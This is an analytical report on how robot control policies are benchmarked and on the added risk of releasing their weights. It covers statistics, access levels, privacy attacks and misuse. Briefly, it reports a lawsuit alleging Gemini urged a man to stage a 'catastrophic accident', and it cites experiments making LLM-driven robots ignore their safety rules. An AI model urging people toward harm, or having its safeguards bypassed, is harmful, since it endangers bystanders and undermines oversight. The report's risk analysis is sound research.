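Runway reported in November 2026 that Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 episodes on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark with a leaderboard run by Nvidia. FLUX 3 Action reached 42.9%, Cosmos3 Nano 36.8% and π0.5 28.0%.

If every episode is independent, the standard test divides the gap by its standard error:

*z* = (0.462 − 0.429) / √[2 × 0.4455 × 0.5545 / 1,200] = 0.033 / 0.0203 ≈ 1.6,

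where 0.4455 is the average of the two rates. A gap is significant at the 5% level when *z* exceeds 1.96, so Praxis-1's lead over FLUX 3 Action isn't clear. Two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. The leads over Cosmos3 Nano and π0.5 are clear, with *z* of about 4.7 and 9.2.

However, the episodes may not be independent. The benchmark has 120 tasks, so an even split would give ten episodes per task. Runway doesn't say how it divided the episodes or whether both policies started from the same scenes, and these details could change the conclusion in either direction.

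Testing both policies on the same scenes can make a lead easier to detect. If both faced the same 1,200 scenes, only those where one succeeded and the other failed help show which is better. Praxis-1 won about 40 more of these scenes than it lost, and *z* is 40 divided by the square root of the number of such scenes. Two policies with unrelated results would differ on about 594 scenes, which gives a *z* of 1.6 again. If they differed on only 300, with 170 wins and 130 losses for Praxis-1, *z* would be 2.3 and the lead would be significant.

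Counting repeated episodes of the same task as independent can overstate the evidence that one policy will do better on new tasks. Suppose each task was run ten times and the two policies had identical results on 104 tasks, while Praxis-1 won every episode of ten other tasks and lost every episode of another six. Counting episodes gives 100 wins against 60 and a *z* of 3.2, while counting tasks gives ten wins against six and a *z* of 1.0. The episode count supports a claim about these particular tasks, but a buyer who wants to predict performance on new tasks should use the task count.

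A file listing the task, starting scene and outcome of every episode would let anyone make both calculations. Until one is published, readers can reasonably conclude that Praxis-1 and FLUX 3 Action had similar success rates on this benchmark, both well above that of π0.5.

### Blind comparisons in other laboratories

Developers choose their own tasks, scenes and competing models, so even a careful test may favour their model. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads those choices across seven academic institutions that use the same Franka-based robot platform. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies and receives their network addresses but not their names. The evaluator then sets up any scene, writes any instruction and runs both policies from the same starting position. They give each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, say which was better and explain why.

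A statistical model turns these preferences into a ranking. In its basic form, the model assigns each policy an ability *θ*, and the probability that A beats B is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ*ᴬ − *θ*ᴮ)). If A's ability is 1 higher than B's, A should win 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues added terms for the difficulty of each type of task, because a task that is trivial or impossible for both policies provides little evidence of which is better.

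Evaluators tested the paired-comparison method on seven policies with 612 comparisons. After each comparison, they also ran the other five policies on the same task, which brought the total to 4,284 trials and provided a reference ranking. The ranking from paired comparisons matched this reference better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

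RoboArena had an advantage over tests conducted elsewhere because the reference ranking came from the same scenes and evaluators as its paired comparisons. The result still supports the main argument that a policy meant for many scenes needs to be tested in many scenes.

RoboArena lets developers have their claims tested while keeping their weights private. Developers host their own policies, and the robots fetch actions over the internet. However, outsiders must trust that the hosted version is the one the developer sells or describes. Atreya and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't studied dishonest evaluators, and that developers may learn to optimise for the ranking.

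Academic evaluators can also have a stake in the outcome. The strongest policy in the pool used FAST, and Karl Pertsch, one of RoboArena's three core contributors, was first author on the FAST paper. Hiding the policies' names is a good safeguard against such interests.

### Hosted robots and low-cost copies

RoboChallenge, which began in 2025, keeps the robots in one place. Developers submit a checkpoint or a connection to their model, and the organisers run it on a set of 30 tasks, using reference images to position the objects. Every model is tested on the same robots and scenes, and developers don't have to buy hardware. Huang and colleagues object that developers have to wait for someone else to run the tests and can't investigate a failure immediately.

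Huang and colleagues' VLA-REPLICA tests robot control policies on a rig that any laboratory can build for about $1,050. The rig consists of a small SO-101 arm, two cameras and a photographer's light box, and comes with 500 demonstrations of ten tasks. The team used those demonstrations to fine-tune six pretrained policies and train three simpler ones from scratch. They ran each policy 15 times per task, first in familiar conditions and then, for eight of the tasks, with new colours, objects or counts.

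| Policy | Familiar conditions, 150 trials | Changed conditions, 120 trials |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 53% | 39% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 42% | 35% |
| MolmoAct 2 | 39% | 47% |

These results are less favorable to MolmoAct 2 than Ai2's. MolmoAct 2 beat π0.5 on every task in Ai2's Franka test, but it came third on the familiar tasks here, even though its training data included a large collection from this family of arms. It led in changed conditions, but its eight-point advantage over π0.5 gives a *z* of only about 1.3. Huang and colleagues say that their three rounds of testing don't establish significant differences between policies.

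For all four policies tested on the copy of the rig at a second site, average success rates were within one percentage point of the original's on the familiar tasks and within three on the changed ones. Results for single tasks differed more. π0.5 stacked blocks in 60% of trials on the copy and 33% on the original, but the copy's figure comes from only five trials.

When Huang and colleagues asked for a number of repetitions that the demonstrations didn't include, such as pressing a button four times instead of three, no policy succeeded more than 27% of the time on any task.

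### When the developer pays for the test

Ai2 hired Cortex AI, a robotics data and evaluation company, to compare five policies after fine-tuning on two-armed tasks. MolmoAct 2 averaged 0.51, ahead of OpenVLA-OFT (0.36), π0.5 (0.32), Cosmos Policy (0.16) and X-VLA (0.05). It came first on seven of eight tasks, including making popcorn and returning a test tube to its tray.

Ai2 calls this a third-party benchmark, but Cortex AI had also helped to curate the 720 hours of two-armed demonstrations that Ai2 used to train MolmoAct 2. Cortex AI therefore had a commercial relationship with Ai2, whose model was being tested. If the test tasks or scenes resembled those demonstrations, MolmoAct 2 would have had an advantage even if the evaluators were honest.

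Fine-tuning can also introduce bias, because someone has to choose the settings for each policy. X-VLA's 0.05 may reflect a weak policy or poorly chosen settings. In the simulated tests described earlier, one unsuitable setting reduced X-VLA's success rate to zero.

Payment alone is a weak reason to dismiss the result. Somebody has to pay for robots and staff, the developer often has the strongest reason to do so, and an evaluation company that flatters its clients risks its reputation. Ai2 also disclosed the payment and the company's work on the dataset. But its announcement omits the number of trials, how Cortex AI calculated the scores and whether the operators knew which policy was running, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval or judge the risk of bias.

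A developer who commissions a test can make it more convincing by choosing an evaluator that did not help produce the training data. The contract should let the evaluator select the tasks, invite rival developers to check how their own models are configured, and publish the results whichever model performs best.

### Simulated benchmarks

Simulation makes large tests affordable. The Toyota team ran more than 47,000 simulated trials alongside 1,800 real ones, and could give every policy exactly the same starting scenes. After the main tests, the team found it had normalised some training data with statistics from the wrong source. Repeating all the real trials would have cost too much, so it estimated the effect of the error in simulation. The difference was small in ordinary conditions, but the corrected policy did better when conditions changed.

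LIBERO, the simulated tabletop benchmark used in several experiments above, has become too easy to separate good policies. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* tested six released policies in 6,000 trials each and reports average success rates from 96.5% to 98.1%, a spread of 1.58 percentage points. With so many trials, that spread might be statistically significant, but it would rarely be a good reason to choose one policy over another.

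The policies differed much more when the conditions changed. When the researchers varied the camera, robot, lighting, background, image noise or layout, the policies' averages differed by up to 14.62 points. When they reworded the instructions without changing the meaning, the averages differed by up to 31.08 points. Camera and robot changes lowered success the most, to averages of 58% and 60%, while average success under new lighting was 95%.

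Only three of the six evaluations followed the official procedure closely enough for strict comparison. The same pattern held among those three, with ranges of 1.36, 14.62 and 23.10 points.

A high LIBERO score doesn't show that a policy follows instructions. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) took scenes with several objects and asked for a different object from the usual one. Four policies that had succeeded in at least 98% of ordinary trials still went for the usual object in 86.5% to 98.3% of the new trials. The training data had paired each scene with one task, so the policies could select the task from the image alone. When π0.5 received a random sentence instead of an instruction, it still completed the original task in 66% of trials on one part of the benchmark, but in only 12% on another part where language mattered more.

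### Do simulated rankings hold on real robots?

Jiang and colleagues found the same failure on physical robots. When asked for a different object, π0.5 went for the usual one in 80.8% of real trials and GR00T N1.7 did so in 94.2%, close to the 86.5% and 96.5% measured in simulation. In this case, a simulated test designed to expose a specific weakness predicted real behaviour well.

Rankings by overall success are less dependable. In the Toyota study, the pretrained policy with fine-tuning beat policies trained from scratch both in simulation and on real robots. Without fine-tuning, it was statistically indistinguishable from them in simulation but worse on real robots in ordinary conditions. The simulation average covered 16 tasks and the real-robot average covered three, which may explain some of the disagreement.

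Surprisingly, two of the Toyota tasks had higher success rates on real robots than in simulation. For one of them, turning a mug upright, the likely cause was the simulator's time limit, which ended attempts that were about to succeed. When the researchers applied the same limit to the real recordings, the real success rate fell to about the simulated rate. They couldn't explain the other case, which involved moving a kiwi fruit.

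On ordinary LIBERO tasks, GR00T N1.7 scored slightly higher than π0.5, at 97.9% against 96.5%. Under changed conditions in simulation, π0.5 led by 85.3% to 75.1%, and it also led on Huang and colleagues' real robot setup. Only the harder simulated test gave the same ranking as the real one. One pair of models is very little evidence, and the papers tested different checkpoints. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* used released checkpoints without further training, while Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the policies on their own demonstrations.

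Developers can reasonably use simulation to find weaknesses in a policy and to compare versions of it over thousands of trials. A claim about a physical robot still needs trials on that robot, particularly when one policy beats another by only a few percentage points in simulation.

### What to publish with a success rate

Readers can check a reported success rate when the developer publishes the number of trials for each task and the definition of success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also ask for the dates and order of the trials, pictures of the starting scenes, and an explanation of how those scenes relate to the training data. They encourage researchers to release recordings of the trials, as Ai2 did on 28 May, so that others can count the successes again or apply a different scoring rule.

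Descriptions of failures can be more useful than the success rate. In one of Kress-Gazit's examples, two policies had to put an energy bar on a tray. One succeeded 13 times out of 20 and the other 14, so the rates gave no reason to prefer either. But when the first policy failed, it was usually because it didn't grasp the bar or dropped it too early, while the second picked the bar up every time and sometimes put it in the wrong place.

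## Estimating the harm a release could add

A developer judging a release has to consider what people could do without the policy, as well as the policy's success rate. Even a policy that succeeds every time adds no risk of misuse if a harmful user could get the same result just as easily by controlling the robot remotely.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term marginal risk for this in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed. It is the extent to which a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. For one kind of harm, it can be written as

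Δ = *N*₁*p*₁*H*₁ − *N*₀*p*₀*H*₀,

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *p* is the share that succeed and *H* is the average harm of a success. The subscript 1 means with the release and 0 means without it.

Suppose ten people a year try to cause some kind of damage with existing tools, and 20% succeed. After a release, 12 people a year try and 25% succeed. Successes rise from two to three a year, so the release adds one. Robot developers rarely have any of these figures, but evidence about how many people would try, or how often they would succeed, with and without the release would improve the estimate.

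Comparing each new model only with the best public one can hide a trend. If ten successive models each raise the success rate of an attack by two percentage points, every release looks almost harmless, yet the rate climbs from, say, 5% to 25%. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up in this way. A developer can guard against this by comparing a new model both with the best public one and with what was available on a fixed earlier date.

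### Questions for a robot model

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) set out a procedure for estimating the risk that open models add and tried it on two kinds of misuse. It judged the added risk to be low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, but considerable for making fake intimate images of real people, which it also judged hard to defend against.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the procedure's six steps. The table adapts them to robots, using the example of an employee who wants to ruin samples with a laboratory's robot arm.

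| Step | Question for a robot model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse it, for what, and on which robot? | An employee with access to one fixed arm |
| Existing risk | Could they do it with teleoperation, a scripted movement, a commercial drone or a model that is already public? | Yes, with a short script or by hand |
| Existing defences | What stands in their way now? | Locked rooms, cameras, colleagues |
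| Added risk | How much time, skill or exposure would the release save them? | Little, because the samples are always in the same place |
| New defences | Would present defences still work, and what could strengthen them? | Yes, since an emergency stop works whatever software moves the arm |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions could change the answer? | The laboratory puts the arm on a mobile base |

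A developer could collect the evidence needed for the fourth step by experiment. Two groups would get the same robot and a harmless task that requires the same skills as the harmful one. One group would use the new model and the other would use existing tools. By the formula in the previous section, each group would need about 80 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40%. None of the works discussed here reports such a test for a robot policy, so their estimates of added risk are based on argument.

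As its developers acknowledge, the procedure also doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness, or count what people lose when a developer withholds a model.

### Why the added risk of misuse may be small

A downloaded policy can do nothing physical without a robot. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report on open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), made a similar point about chemical and biological weapons. Designing a weapon may not be the hardest part, because producing it still takes expertise and laboratory equipment. NTIA examined only two risks, these weapons and cyberattacks, and found the marginal risk of open models unclear for both. OpenVLA would have fallen below the 10-billion-parameter threshold that the report mentions.

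Robots are much easier to obtain than a weapons laboratory, and some of the research rigs described earlier cost a few thousand dollars or less. But these rigs are small robotic arms attached to a table, so their reach and strength limit the harm they could do more than their price does. Drones are also cheap, but they can travel, so reach limits their harm less.

The need for computing power is a weak obstacle to misusing robot control models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the largest open models take so much computing power and expertise to run and adapt that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Their framework, written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, concerns general-purpose models. A robot policy, by contrast, can run on one consumer graphics card, so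 most of the protection has to come from the need for a suitable robot body.

Policies also fail often. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), which argues for more research on the dangers of robot models, puts typical success rates at 80% to 90% in controlled benchmarks. A five-step plan would work 33% to 59% of the time if each step succeeded independently at those rates. The figure would probably be lower in an unfamiliar building.

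However, an attacker may be able to retry. Someone with a 30% chance of success per attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Retrying works only if a failure neither breaks the robot nor attracts attention, so a model's unreliability gives more protection on a busy street than in a private room where the attacker controls the lighting and the position of every object.

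The best argument that a release adds little risk is that substitutes already exist. Righetti and Boulanin (2026) describe in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* how armed groups such as the Islamic State have misused commercial drones and open-source control software for almost a decade. Ukrainian drone makers use Betaflight, an open flight controller, in drones that explode on impact. Neither example depends on a VLA. A group that already has such tools gains little from a policy that can do simple tasks such as putting an apple on a plate.

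Armed groups and armies adopted open robotics tools once they found them useful, which also weakens the common reassurance that nobody would bother to misuse research software. Righetti and Boulanin rightly add that military use isn't always misuse, but their examples show that a developer's civilian intentions have little influence on who downloads the code.

The baseline should also include general-purpose models. Gemini 4 Argon can control a robot arm by writing code, so some attackers could use it instead of a downloaded policy. It is an imperfect substitute because Google can monitor a model it hosts, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use their copies.

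### The case for caution

The Physical AI Safety Institute argues that a chatbot pursuing a harmful goal in the physical world has to persuade somebody to act, whereas a robot model can act directly. The institute concedes that in mid-2026 it would still be easier for a leading AI system to persuade people than to control a robot.

The institute's main illustration is a lawsuit that alleges Google's Gemini told a man to stage a "catastrophic accident" involving a truck at a storage site near Miami. He waited, but no truck came and he went home. The institute says a robot would have avoided the human bottleneck. But in this account the man went to the site as instructed, and a robot would also have been stopped because there was no truck.

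The argument also changes when the person who downloads the weights is the one with the harmful goal. That person is already willing to cause harm, and could use teleoperation or a drone without being present. A policy can remove the need for continuous control, so one person might start several robots, or use a robot where the radio link fails. These advantages are real, but narrower than the institute's example suggests.

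Fine-tuning on a small number of demonstrations has a similar limit. To record the 50 or so demonstrations that some policies need, a harmful user must already have a robot that can do the task and must teleoperate it through the task each time. Fine-tuning therefore saves little effort for a single act. It matters more for acts that someone wants to repeat or to run on many robots at once.

Righetti and Boulanin are more concerned about general models that work across many robot bodies. They call these models increasingly "misuse-ready" because users have less engineering to do. A model that needed no demonstrations for a new task would remove the limit on fine-tuning described above, so zero-shot success on new tasks and bodies is a better warning sign than a high score on a familiar benchmark.

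Bengio and colleagues point out that people can also remove the safeguards in released weights. How much this matters depends on whether the policy had any safeguards. Perlo and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers got robots that use language models to ignore their safety rules. A policy that outputs only joint positions may never have learned to refuse anything, so an assessment should assume that it will attempt anything it can do.

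### Rising capability and embodiment gain

An assessment can go out of date quickly because open-weight policies are improving. On the RoboLab-120 benchmark, Praxis-1 scored 18 percentage points higher than π0.5, whose weights had become public 14 months earlier. Companies that build robot models or humanoids have raised more than $18.7 billion, according to the Physical AI Safety Institute, which argues that robots in use will produce the data to improve them further. This investment doesn't guarantee results.

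Reassuring findings can quickly become outdated. In 2024, the NTIA reported that no current model gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. The NTIA's finding may have been correct in 2024, but a developer who relied on it a year later would have been careless.

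A model's abilities can also grow after release without any change to its weights. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the improvement in capability from connecting a model to sensors and motors "embodiment gain". A language model that gives bad advice becomes a physical hazard when its output moves a robot arm. Testing the model alone before release can miss these added abilities and risks. Goemans and colleagues discuss embodiment as a future problem and don't measure the gain.

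For a robot policy, the equivalent question is what happens when someone moves it to a more capable body. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Hwang and colleagues found that all five of their policies failed in most trials with a new gripper, so a change of body often reduces capability. But Runway's partners adapted one Praxis-1 checkpoint to three very different robots. A developer who has tested a policy only on a light tabletop arm therefore can't assume that others will use it only on similar arms. The assessment should include the strongest body for which fine-tuning is plausible.

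### Publishing weights is irreversible

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that the release can't be undone. Bengio and colleagues explain that hosting platforms can remove a file, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still use and share it.

Information about a model's risks is more valuable before release than after, because a release can't be undone. Suppose a developer sees a 5% chance that a model will enable 100 units of harm, and six months of testing would reveal the problem four times out of five. Waiting would avoid 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 units of expected harm. If six months of earlier public use is worth 3 units, waiting is better. If the chance of harm is only 2%, waiting avoids 1.6 units and immediate release is better. These numbers are invented, but the real disagreement is about how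 likely harm is, how good the tests are and how much benefit is lost by waiting.

The argument for waiting to release a model is weak when an equally capable one is already public, because anyone who would misuse the new model can use the public one instead. The argument is strongest when the model can do something no public model can. Hosted or limited access can reduce the drawbacks of waiting, because it lets some people use the model in the meantime.

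*Beyond the Binary* also warns that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far isn't evidence of safety. That is slightly overstated, since years without a known attack are some evidence if many people could have carried one out. For robot policies, the evidence is weak because few people own capable robots and nobody tracks most downloads. An investigator who found a robot at a crime scene might also struggle to tell which checkpoint it had used.

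### Accidents

Failures make a policy less useful to an attacker, but they are also the main cause of accidents, even when the user means well. A developer who argues that a release would do little harm because the policy is unreliable should explain what the robot does when it fails, such as whether it stops above the table or swings across it.

Perlo and colleagues cite reports of rising industrial injuries after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. Those reports are a reason to take accidents seriously, but they don't show how many injuries public weights would add. The right comparison is with what users would use without those weights, such as an older open model, a hand-written program or no robot at all.

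A safer model can still lead to more accidents. If a new policy halves the rate of dangerous failures per hour but people run it for three times as many hours, accidents rise by half. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the extra hours achieve and who bears the risk. A visitor who doesn't know that a robot arm can move hasn't chosen to take the risk, unlike a researcher who decides to stand beside it.

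Open release makes some accidents more likely because the developer doesn't control the installation. A user may load the wrong action statistics, fit a stronger gripper or set the motors to push harder than the developer did. Tse and colleagues describe two further problems that affect open models in general. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the user means no harm. Products built on the same base model may also share its flaws, and a corrected version helps only users who install it.

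Some of these hazards existed before learned policies. A scripted arm can also hit someone, and factories deal with this through fences, force limits and emergency stops, which don't require understanding the model. These measures are harder to apply in a home, where the robot has to work close to people, so where a robot is expected to be used may affect accident risk more than whether its weights are published.

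### Privacy

A policy can reveal something about its training recordings even when the developer keeps them private. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether an outsider with a recording could tell if a policy was trained on it. They fine-tuned OpenVLA and π0-FAST on half of the demonstrations in each of four groups of LIBERO tasks and kept the other half for comparison.

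One method gives the policy an image and instruction from the recording and compares its action with the recorded one. A close match suggests that the policy was trained on that example. Peng and colleagues measured how well this works using AUC, the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen training example above a randomly chosen unused one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For single moments from a recording, the method averaged 0.92 on OpenVLA and 0.97 on π0-FAST. For whole recordings, a test using only the smoothness of OpenVLA's actions reached 0.999.

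This attack needs only the policy's actions, so keeping the weights private doesn't prevent it. Publishing them also gives an attacker the probabilities that the model assigns to each action token, which a hosted service can withhold. When Peng and colleagues tested π0-FAST, allowing one false alarm per thousand examples not used in training, the attack identified 95% of the training examples using the probabilities and an average of 29% using the actions alone. With OpenVLA, the attack worked better using the actions, with an AUC of 0.92 against 0.81 using the probabilities. The privacy risk that publishing weights adds, compared with hosting, therefore depends on the model.

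The results come from a simulated benchmark and policies trained many times over on a small dataset. A model trained only once or twice on each of millions of recordings would probably reveal less. The attacker also needs to have the recording already, so the method can confirm that a household's footage went into training but can't produce that footage. People who suspect that a company used their recordings without permission could use the same test.

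A policy adapted to one person can expose more about them than a general policy would. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in robots that use foundation models, describes research in which anyone who had a personalised policy could run it and infer the user's preferences from the robot's behaviour. A developer may therefore decide that the general checkpoint is safe to publish but the version fine-tuned in a customer's home isn't.

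Open weights can also protect privacy. The Physical AI Safety Institute describes a home robot as a moving camera and microphone that knows the floor plan and the owner's schedule. With open weights, the policy can run on a computer in the house and the images can stay there, whereas a hosted policy has to receive them over a network. Publishing a model may therefore reduce the total privacy risk, provided that the training recordings stay private.

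### Three kinds of model

The term "robot model" covers systems with very different risks. The table compares a policy for a tabletop arm, a controller that moves a legged robot, and a model that coordinates several robots.

| | Tabletop arm policy | Legged-robot controller | Multi-robot coordination model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it decides | How to move objects within reach | How to balance and carry out a movement | Where each robot moves in relation to the others |
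| Body it needs | One arm and its cameras | A walking robot with suitable joints | A group of drones or ground robots |
| Closest substitute | Teleoperation or a script | The controller supplied with the robot | Older group controllers, or several pilots |
| What it could add to misuse | Repeated actions without an operator | Movement over difficult ground | Control of many robots by one person |
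| Typical accident | A trapped hand or a thrown object | A heavy robot falls on someone | Several robots collide |
| What would raise concern | Success on a mobile base in unfamiliar rooms | Transfer to strong robots outdoors | Transfer to new missions and larger groups |

For now, the tabletop policy probably adds the least to deliberate misuse. The arm can't leave the table, and a person can control it directly. But a general VLA may be a tabletop policy only because its developers tested it on a table, so the description should cover what the weights could do after fine-tuning.

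A walking controller lets a robot get to more places but usually doesn't choose where it goes. The risk it adds depends on how much better it is than the controller that came with the robot. If the original already handles stairs and rough ground, another one adds little risk. A controller that brought those abilities to a cheaper or stronger machine would deserve a closer look.

Coordination models deserve the most caution of the three. In *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one controller for six kinds of drone mission, including patrol, exploration and racing. They give each arrangement of the drones an energy, a sum of terms that rises when drones are too close together, near obstacles or off course. The training reward is the negative of this energy, so the drones learn to seek low-energy arrangements. Combining the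 terms differently defines a different mission, and the trained controller switches between missions without retraining.

That flexibility is useful for search and monitoring, but it also removes engineering work that might have slowed a harmful user. In simulation, the controller succeeded in 96% to 100% of trials with groups of 10 to 100 drones. It also worked on two kinds of physical drone, including in woodland without satellite positioning, though one of the physical tests used eight drones that weighed 29 grams each. Estimating the harm a release could add also requires comparing the controller with older ones. Two existing controllers remained safe in sparse settings but deteriorated in crowded ones, so the new one adds most where there are many drones or obstacles.

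Separately released components can be more capable when combined. In *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (2026), a coordination model directed four-legged robots in a cooperative pursuit, while a separate learned controller on each robot handled walking. Neither could carry out the pursuit alone, so assessing each separately would miss what they can do together. A developer should therefore ask what a model can do when combined with components that are already public.

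Righetti and Boulanin likewise rank swarm research above surgical robotics in its potential for misuse. They suggest a matrix that scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies them. The matrix is a quick way to start a discussion, but it gives a frequent minor harm (3 × 1) the same score as a rare severe one (1 × 3). The published example is also inconsistent: it labels a score of 3 "medium" in the matrix and "low" in the key. Because the matrix measures total risk, a developer would have to fill it in twice, with and without the release, to estimate the added harm.

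In an essay for IEEE Spectrum, the same two researchers argue that misuse of open robotics is more likely to cause harm than misuse of nuclear or biological research, because home-made robotic weapons require fewer resources. This is plausible, and the drone cases support it. But the argument doesn't cover severity, which could be far greater for a biological weapon, and it doesn't mean that every robot policy needs the controls used in those fields. Both researchers say that robotics should remain open and that indiscriminate closure would do great damage.

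### How researchers answer the NeurIPS safeguards question

The NeurIPS checklist includes a question on whether a paper describes safeguards for releasing models or data with "a high risk for misuse". Its examples are pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Under the guidelines, an answer of "not applicable" means the paper poses no such risks.

Ge and colleagues chose "not applicable" for their work on pretraining robot policies with human video. They said that they release no high-risk generative models, scraped datasets or deployed robots that directly enable misuse, and that any real deployment should take place under controlled safety constraints.

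Their answer is sound for misuse, but there is a stronger reason for it than the absence of a generative model, since a policy can cause harm without generating text or pictures. The pretraining produces a visual encoder, which turns images into features and can't move a robot until someone trains another network on demonstrations. The question will deserve another look when they release their code. In their remark about safety constraints, they acknowledge a risk of accidents, which the checklist item doesn't cover. Elsewhere on the checklist, they say the work has no obvious negative social impact.

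Other papers give the same answer. *Skill-Adaptive Noise Scheduling for Diffusion Policies* (2026) states only that it poses no such risks and gives no reasons that a reader could check. *NS-VLA* (2026) explains that its manipulation policy learned from public simulation benchmarks and isn't a generative model or a scraped dataset. *PACE* (2026) releases checkpoints for specific tasks on a simulated benchmark and says they are not high-risk. Narrow training in simulation is a reasonable argument for low risk, since such policies often need more work before they can control a real robot.

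*OnlyAct* (2026) comes closest to a marginal-risk assessment. It compares the misuse risk of its video world model with that of AdaWorld, the model it is built on, and finds them similar. A reader can check that claim by testing both models. But if every new model is considered acceptable because it is about as risky as the last one, small increases in risk can accumulate unnoticed, so the comparison also needs a fixed baseline.

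*RoboAlign-R1* (2026) gives the best justification of the group because it explains why the risk is low and what would change that judgement. Its models cover only single-arm tabletop manipulation and can't generate people or open-ended scenes. The paper promises to reconsider restricted access and safety filters if the project extends to more robot bodies or open-ended video.

Authors can give different answers for similar reasons, so a "yes" doesn't necessarily mean that a project is riskier or more careful. *Humanoid Horizon* (2026), which trains humanoids to walk and handle objects, answers "yes" because an appendix briefly notes its safeguards, but it gives the same kind of reason as the others: its models run only in simulation and pose limited misuse risk. These seven papers are too few to show how the whole field answers.

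"Not applicable" is often defensible for a tabletop policy, as long as readers don't take it to mean that accidents and privacy harms are impossible. The same answer would be hard to defend for a controller that directs many drones outdoors, unless evidence supported it. In either case, the authors could name the robot they tested and the strongest robot the model might plausibly control. They could also compare the model with teleoperation and the best public alternative, and report the model's success rate in unfamiliar places. They could date the assessment and say which new robot body or ability would make them repeat it.

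## Choosing who gets access and which safeguards apply

A developer who has doubts about publishing a model can still let some people use it. On 30 July 2026, Google announced three related robot models with different kinds of access (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Only early-access partners can use Gemini Robotics 2, a VLA that can make a humanoid walk, crouch and pick things up, and Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a smaller VLA that runs on the robot without a network connection. But any developer can use Gemini Robotics ER 2, a hosted model that plans a task and leaves the movement to a VLA or other control software.

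A user can turn the most widely available of the three models into a robot controller by connecting it to a robot's software, even though it looks like the safest one to share because it produces text instead of motor commands. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the model directed Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to fetch a snack. Google has published the code.

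### Seven levels of access

The table lists the options from most to least restrictive. The Qwen entry dates from mid-2026, when *Tencent and Qwen Trained Robot Policies Without Teleoperation* described the pilot.

| Access | Robot example and terms | What outsiders can verify | Misuse it hinders | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Figure's Helix, for the company's own humanoids | What papers and videos show | Nearly all use by outsiders, unless someone steals the file | Nobody else can test or benefit from the model |
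| Selected testers | Gemini Robotics 2, for early-access partners | Success on the testers' own tasks, if they may publish it | Use by strangers | Vetting and supporting each tester |
| Hosted inference | Gemini Robotics ER 2, for any developer, but not for safety-critical work | Success on their own robots, while that version stays online | Uses that the host can detect and cut off | Servers, network delay, and images leaving the building |
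| On-device under contract | Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, for trusted testers | The same as for testers, plus speed without a network | Use by strangers, but little by a customer | Contracts, and protecting a file on someone else's robot |
| Gated download | Qwen's manipulation model, for companies in a pilot | For approved users, whatever the weights can show | Anonymous use, until somebody leaks the file | Vetting, and excluding people without an institution |
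| Staged release | Praxis-1, for partners in September and everyone from 11 November | Little at first, much more later | Misuse during the early stages | Delay |
| Open download | MolmoAct 2, for anyone | Whatever the published parts allow | None | The developer can't monitor use or recall copies |

With a tester programme, the developer knows who has the model but not how they will change it. When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the first On-Device model, testers could sign up for a software kit that let them try it in simulation and adapt it with 50 to 100 demonstrations. Google's safety tests cover the original model, so a tester who fine-tunes it has to test the result again.

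Google DeepMind's product page for *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* still listed the model's status as "Trusted testers" in late November 2026. A contract matters more for this model than for a hosted one, because Google can't observe requests on an offline robot. The weights are also stored on the customer's own hardware, where a thief or a careless employee could copy them.

A developer that hosts its model has more control, but may still know little about the robot using it. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbids safety-critical uses in healthcare, transport and other areas where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read literally, the last category could cover any robot arm strong enough to break a window. Google can close the account of a customer who breaks this rule, but it may never notice the violation, because a request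 to take a box to the door looks much the same from a hospital as from a warehouse.

Staged release has a precedent in language modelling. In 2019, OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over about nine months, starting with the smallest, so it could look for misuse before each step. Two computer-science graduates trained and published a model of the largest size before OpenAI released its own, so the delay gave OpenAI only as much time as others needed to catch up.

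NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes a staged release as one that widens access over time while the developer evaluates risks and effects. Anthony Barrett, in a comment NTIA quotes, sets a stricter condition, that the weights should stay private until a controlled release has gone on long enough without substantial harm. Praxis-1's partner phase worked differently because Runway had committed to an open model when it announced Praxis-1 in September. The company could still have corrected faults or postponed the release, but cancelling it would have broken that promise.

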